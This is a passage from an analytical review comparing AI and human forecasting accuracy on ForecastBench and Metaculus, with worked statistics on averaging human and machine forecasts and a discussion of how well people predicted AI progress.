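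The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, is itself an ensemble. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyze their reasoning before it produces a probability. When the Institute tested whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, it got a p-value of 0.41. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. As with the 2023 ensemble, these results do not rule out a real difference in either direction, and the Institute says they are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

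ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. The Institute generates dataset questions automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May 2026. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more of them concern one-off events. In July, Cassi became the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

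Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", unlike its own teams. The second objection is only partly fair, because the superforecasters could discuss their reasoning after making their first forecasts. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

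ForecastBench's market questions are also disputed. They include the market's price, which is already a good pooled forecast, so a system can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much seeing the market price improves models' scores on market questions. On ForecastBench's scale, where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Most of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, and they would have done better to submit the price itself, which would have scored about 70.9.

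The objection has less force against the leaders. The superforecasters also saw the market price, and they scored 75.6 to Cassi's 76.6, so both seem to have added something to it. The evidence that either beat the market is less firm. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price the forecasters saw. Of these entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each is significantly better than the price if tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). But the superforecasters' score comes from only 57 resolved market questions, none of which Cassi answered.

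Metaculus avoids both problems by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions at the same time and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the spring 2026 contest, the ten best bots scored −1.25 against ten professionals over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The gap had been −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so the bots had caught up quickly. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

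In the summer contest, which Wilson reported on December 1, 2026, the professionals' lead shrank to 0.26 points (p = 0.935), and they took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring. The change in the team score between the two seasons was far too small to count as further progress.

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20, before the summer round had finished. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters such contests. Luck can have a large effect on a single leaderboard, but a year earlier de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

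Alexander cites the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans. The Metaculus contests against professionals are consistent with AI forecasters equaling them, at least for a team of the ten best bots on questions that resolve within months. There is still no statistically clear AI win over a strong human team forecasting at the same time.

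## Combining human and machine forecasts

In Study 1 of *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, the models and the human crowd forecast separately. Study 2 tested whether two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, could use the crowd's forecasts to improve their own. Each model answered the same 31 tournament questions three times, without internet access. It gave a range of probabilities, and the midpoint counted as its forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues then told it the human median and asked for a revised forecast. Their prompt noted that single forecasters seldom beat crowds but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

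GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 (p = 0.003) and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15 (p < 0.001). Both models changed their forecasts more when their first forecast was further from the human median (r = 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2).

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers averaged each model's first forecast with the human median. These averages scored 0.12, significantly better than the revised forecasts of GPT-4 (p = 0.011) and Claude 2 (p = 0.001). The paper lists the revised scores here as 0.13 and 0.14 rather than 0.14 and 0.15, but the ranking is the same either way. The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat 93 forecasts per model as independent when they cover only 31 questions. A model that always moved halfway to the median would have matched the average, so the models presumably moved too little or moved on the wrong questions.

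The comparison leaves out the human median alone, which is the relevant benchmark for anyone who already has a crowd's forecasts. Given the published scores, averaging the crowd's forecasts with GPT-4's could have beaten the crowd alone only if the two typically differed by more than about 30 percentage points, or about 45 points for Claude 2. Those are large gaps, so the crowd alone may have done as well as the average or better. Study 2 is good evidence that averaging was more accurate than asking these models to revise their forecasts, but not that including the models' forecasts improved on the crowd's.

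### When averaging helps

Suppose the better of two sources has a root-mean-square error of a, the weaker one has b, and their errors have a correlation of r, counting any shared bias as shared error. For yes-or-no questions, a² and b² are simply the Brier scores. The squared error of the average is

(a² + b² + 2rab)/4

If the weaker source's error is 20% larger, so that b = 1.2a, this comes to (0.61 + 0.6r)a². With r = 0.5, the average has a squared error of 0.91a², which is 9% better than the better source alone. With r = 0.9, it is 1.15a², or 15% worse. The average and the better source are equally accurate at r = 0.65. Averaging in a weaker human forecast can therefore improve on a stronger machine forecast if their errors are not too highly correlated.

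Giving the weaker source less weight widens the range in which it helps, up to r = a/b, or 0.83 in this example. But the gains near that limit are negligible. At r = 0.8, the best weight for the weaker source is about 8%, which reduces the squared error by 0.3%.

On yes-or-no questions, two forecasters' errors will be correlated even when their misjudgments are independent, because both errors include the same randomness in the outcome. Suppose chance contributes 0.10 to each forecaster's Brier score and independent misjudgment adds 0.02. Each scores 0.12, and the correlation between their errors is 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. Averaging the two forecasts lowers the score to 0.11, which halves the part due to misjudgment. Combining forecasts can therefore help even when errors are highly correlated, though the gain will look small on the Brier scale.

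In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) at the investment firm Bridgewater combined their AI system's forecasts with prices from a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. The system has ten agents that search the news separately and a supervisor agent that investigates their disagreements. The test used 322 heavily traded markets at five dates each, for a total of 1,610 questions.

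The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. By the formulas above, these figures imply an error correlation of about 0.8, and a plain average would have scored about 0.108, still better than the market. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, however, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, while the combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. The system had been given the market price on those questions and scored 0.085 without it, so its forecasts already drew on what the traders knew.

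Both tests were backtests, so leaked news could have given the machine information the traders didn't have. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they allowed for this on ForecastBench, the system's score changed by less than 0.001, so leaks probably don't explain a gain of 0.005 over the market.

People can improve the accuracy of a better machine in the same way. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025), neuroscientists and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 chose between the real abstract of a study and a copy with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate, but adding a human still improved every team of one, two or three models when the researchers weighted each answer by how confident the person or model was. Adding a human to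 a model also helped more than adding another model, because the models tended to find the same items hard. Without the confidence weights, adding a human did not reliably improve accuracy.

The task concerned results that were already published, so it is only loosely comparable to forecasting events. The researchers also chose items on which the models' lead was small, and they warn that people might have nothing to contribute if the machine were far better than they are.

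### How similar the errors are

Spiro measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when each forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably memorised. Spiro concludes that three such models are equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones.

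That figure is too pessimistic because it counts chance in the outcomes as model error. But chance can't explain the whole correlation. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on these questions, so chance contributed at most about that much to the models' scores of 0.16 to 0.18. That would produce a correlation of only about 0.5 between the models, so they must also have shared many avoidable mistakes. For example, all three overestimated the probability of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

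As described earlier, the test of whether these errors had reached human forecasters was weak. After ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus crowd moved slightly towards the models' answers (r = 0.20), but Spiro could no longer detect the effect after allowing for the crowd's general movement towards the truth. The models may instead have learned these biases from human writing. Before the launch, the crowd's forecasts were too high on largely the same topics as the models' forecasts (r = 0.87, p = 0.053), though this correlation rests on just five topics.

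If so, human and machine errors will overlap even when people never consult a model. The noisy assistant may have made the crowd median less accurate, which suggests that consulting a model before forecasting could increase the overlap. Anyone who plans to average the two forecasts should therefore record the human one before showing people the machine's.

Choosing good weights requires knowing how accurate both sources are. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what people can safely do when they don't know how closely a machine's forecasts track the truth. They looked for a rule that would improve on the human forecast in every case the person considers possible. In their basic model, adding a small fixed multiple of the machine's forecast to the human's does this only if

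γ < δv

Here δ is the smallest possible covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth, γ is the largest possible covariance between human and machine errors, and v is the share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is noise. The condition always holds when the errors are negatively correlated. When they are positively correlated, the machine's forecasts must be informative enough, and the human's noisy enough, to offset the correlation.

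The guarantee shrinks quickly as the errors become more correlated. Suppose the truth and the machine's forecasts both have a variance of 1, with δ = 0.5 and v = 0.4. If the worst-case error correlation is 0, the rule is guaranteed to cut the human's squared error by at least 10%. At 0.24, the guaranteed cut falls to 2.5%, and at 0.47 no gain is guaranteed. The machine might still help, but nobody could know this without a track record.

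Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between the errors of people and GPT-5 models. It was 0.22 for predictions of effect sizes in 43 social-science experiments. A prompt asking for contrarian reasoning changed it to −0.34, and was the only prompt tested that made it negative. The contrarian forecasts were less accurate by themselves but more useful to people. Combining them with the best human-only prediction improved that prediction by 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary forecasts.

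They also report a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, which would leave almost nothing to gain from combining the forecasts, but this figure is doubtful. It is based on squared errors of 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model, about twice the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give, whereas the public's median forecast on that benchmark scored 0.121. The contrarian prompt more than halved the model's error, which would make sense if many of the outcomes were coded the wrong way round.

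### How people use a model's forecast

Averaging human and machine forecasts gives people no chance to question the machine's reasoning or learn from it. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot study in Berkeley of what people do when they have that chance. Its 78 participants worked in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and the other 14 each used one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten questions from a pool of 30 on the prediction market Polymarket, and each member then entered a separate forecast.

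Afterwards, Ming sorted the 42 people who had a model into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" mostly adopted its answer, "validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" developed their reasoning by going back and forth with it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
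| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, only a little better than people without one and far worse than the models alone. Most would have done better by submitting the model's forecast unchanged. The cyborgs beat all four models but not the market, although the paper describes them as matching or exceeding the market.

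The evidence is too weak to conclude that people should be taught to work like cyborgs. Only nine people used that style, and nobody assigned them to it. They also scored higher on tests of reasoning, curiosity and intellectual humility, so they may have been better forecasters to begin with. Because teammates discussed the same questions, these nine people provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would.

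The data also have some oddities. Ming excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, but Brier scores cannot be negative. The scores of people without AI were remarkably close together, given that they answered different sets of ten questions (95% confidence interval for the mean 0.144 to 0.150). Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a preregistered replication.

Few other studies can be compared with this pilot. In its discussion of people forecasting with AI help, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, cites only two trials, Ming's and the 2023 experiment with GPT-4 assistants.

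### Questions about AI progress

Weighting human and machine forecasts is especially hard when the question is how fast AI will improve. The most informative human record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

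However, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three of the questions asked how well the best AI would do by mid-2025 on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Another asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

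| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The ratios matter because a standard way to turn them into weights is to multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to the outcome. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this rule to a bet with fellow researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano reasoned that if they started with equal weight, a gold medal should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, while no gold medal should give Christiano only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. He added that not updating much would also be reasonable, since neither of them had thought carefully about the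 question.

Applying the same rule to the tournament's Olympiad question alone gives the experts 3.7 times the superforecasters' weight. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but this assumes the questions are independent evidence. Anyone who expected slow progress in 2022 was likely to be wrong on all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one question would. If all 38 resolved questions count equally, the groups' similar accuracy suggests roughly equal weights. The tournament can therefore support almost any weighting of experts to superforecasters from 1 to 1 up to 65 to 1, depending on which questions seem relevant and how much their evidence overlaps.

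More questions would help, but estimating a weight precisely takes a great many. Even with 1,610 questions, Alur and colleagues could only narrow the best weight for their machine to between 0.12 and 0.47. With 76 questions, the range was 0.42 to 1.00.

Short-term questions resolve faster, but skill on them may not carry over to longer-term ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked for forecasts about a year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low by about 13 points on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and by 20 points on the cybersecurity test Cybench. These misses are much smaller than those of the 2022 tournament, and a weight based on one-year forecasts could be badly wrong for questions about 2035.

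Language models also change before long-range questions resolve. In 2023, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20 against the Metaculus crowd's 0.07 (lower is better), so giving it any weight would have helped only if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.6. Three years later, the best systems are close to the best human teams, and equal weights look sensible for short-term questions. A plain average is fairly safe when the two sources are similarly accurate. If one source's typical error is 5% larger than the other's, the average's squared error is at most about 5% higher than the better source's.

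People may have underestimated this change too. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. Although parity is short of a win, those dates now look late. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many respondents doubted such a win would mean much, because the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and rich in data. This concern applies especially to long-range forecasts of AI. Good Judgment's answer is to combine superforecasters with AI.

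No published test appears to compare human, machine and combined forecasts on resolved questions about AI progress. Alur and colleagues used some markets on AI and technology but report no separate score for them. The twelve-model ensemble of 2023 scored 0.173 on technology questions, but there were only three.

In Spiro, the three models put the chance of Yes about 25 points too high on average across 24 technology questions. If models also overestimate AI progress while people underestimate it, averaging their forecasts would cancel some of the error. But technology questions cover much more than AI, and the Metaculus crowd was also about 25 points too high on the 16 questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch.
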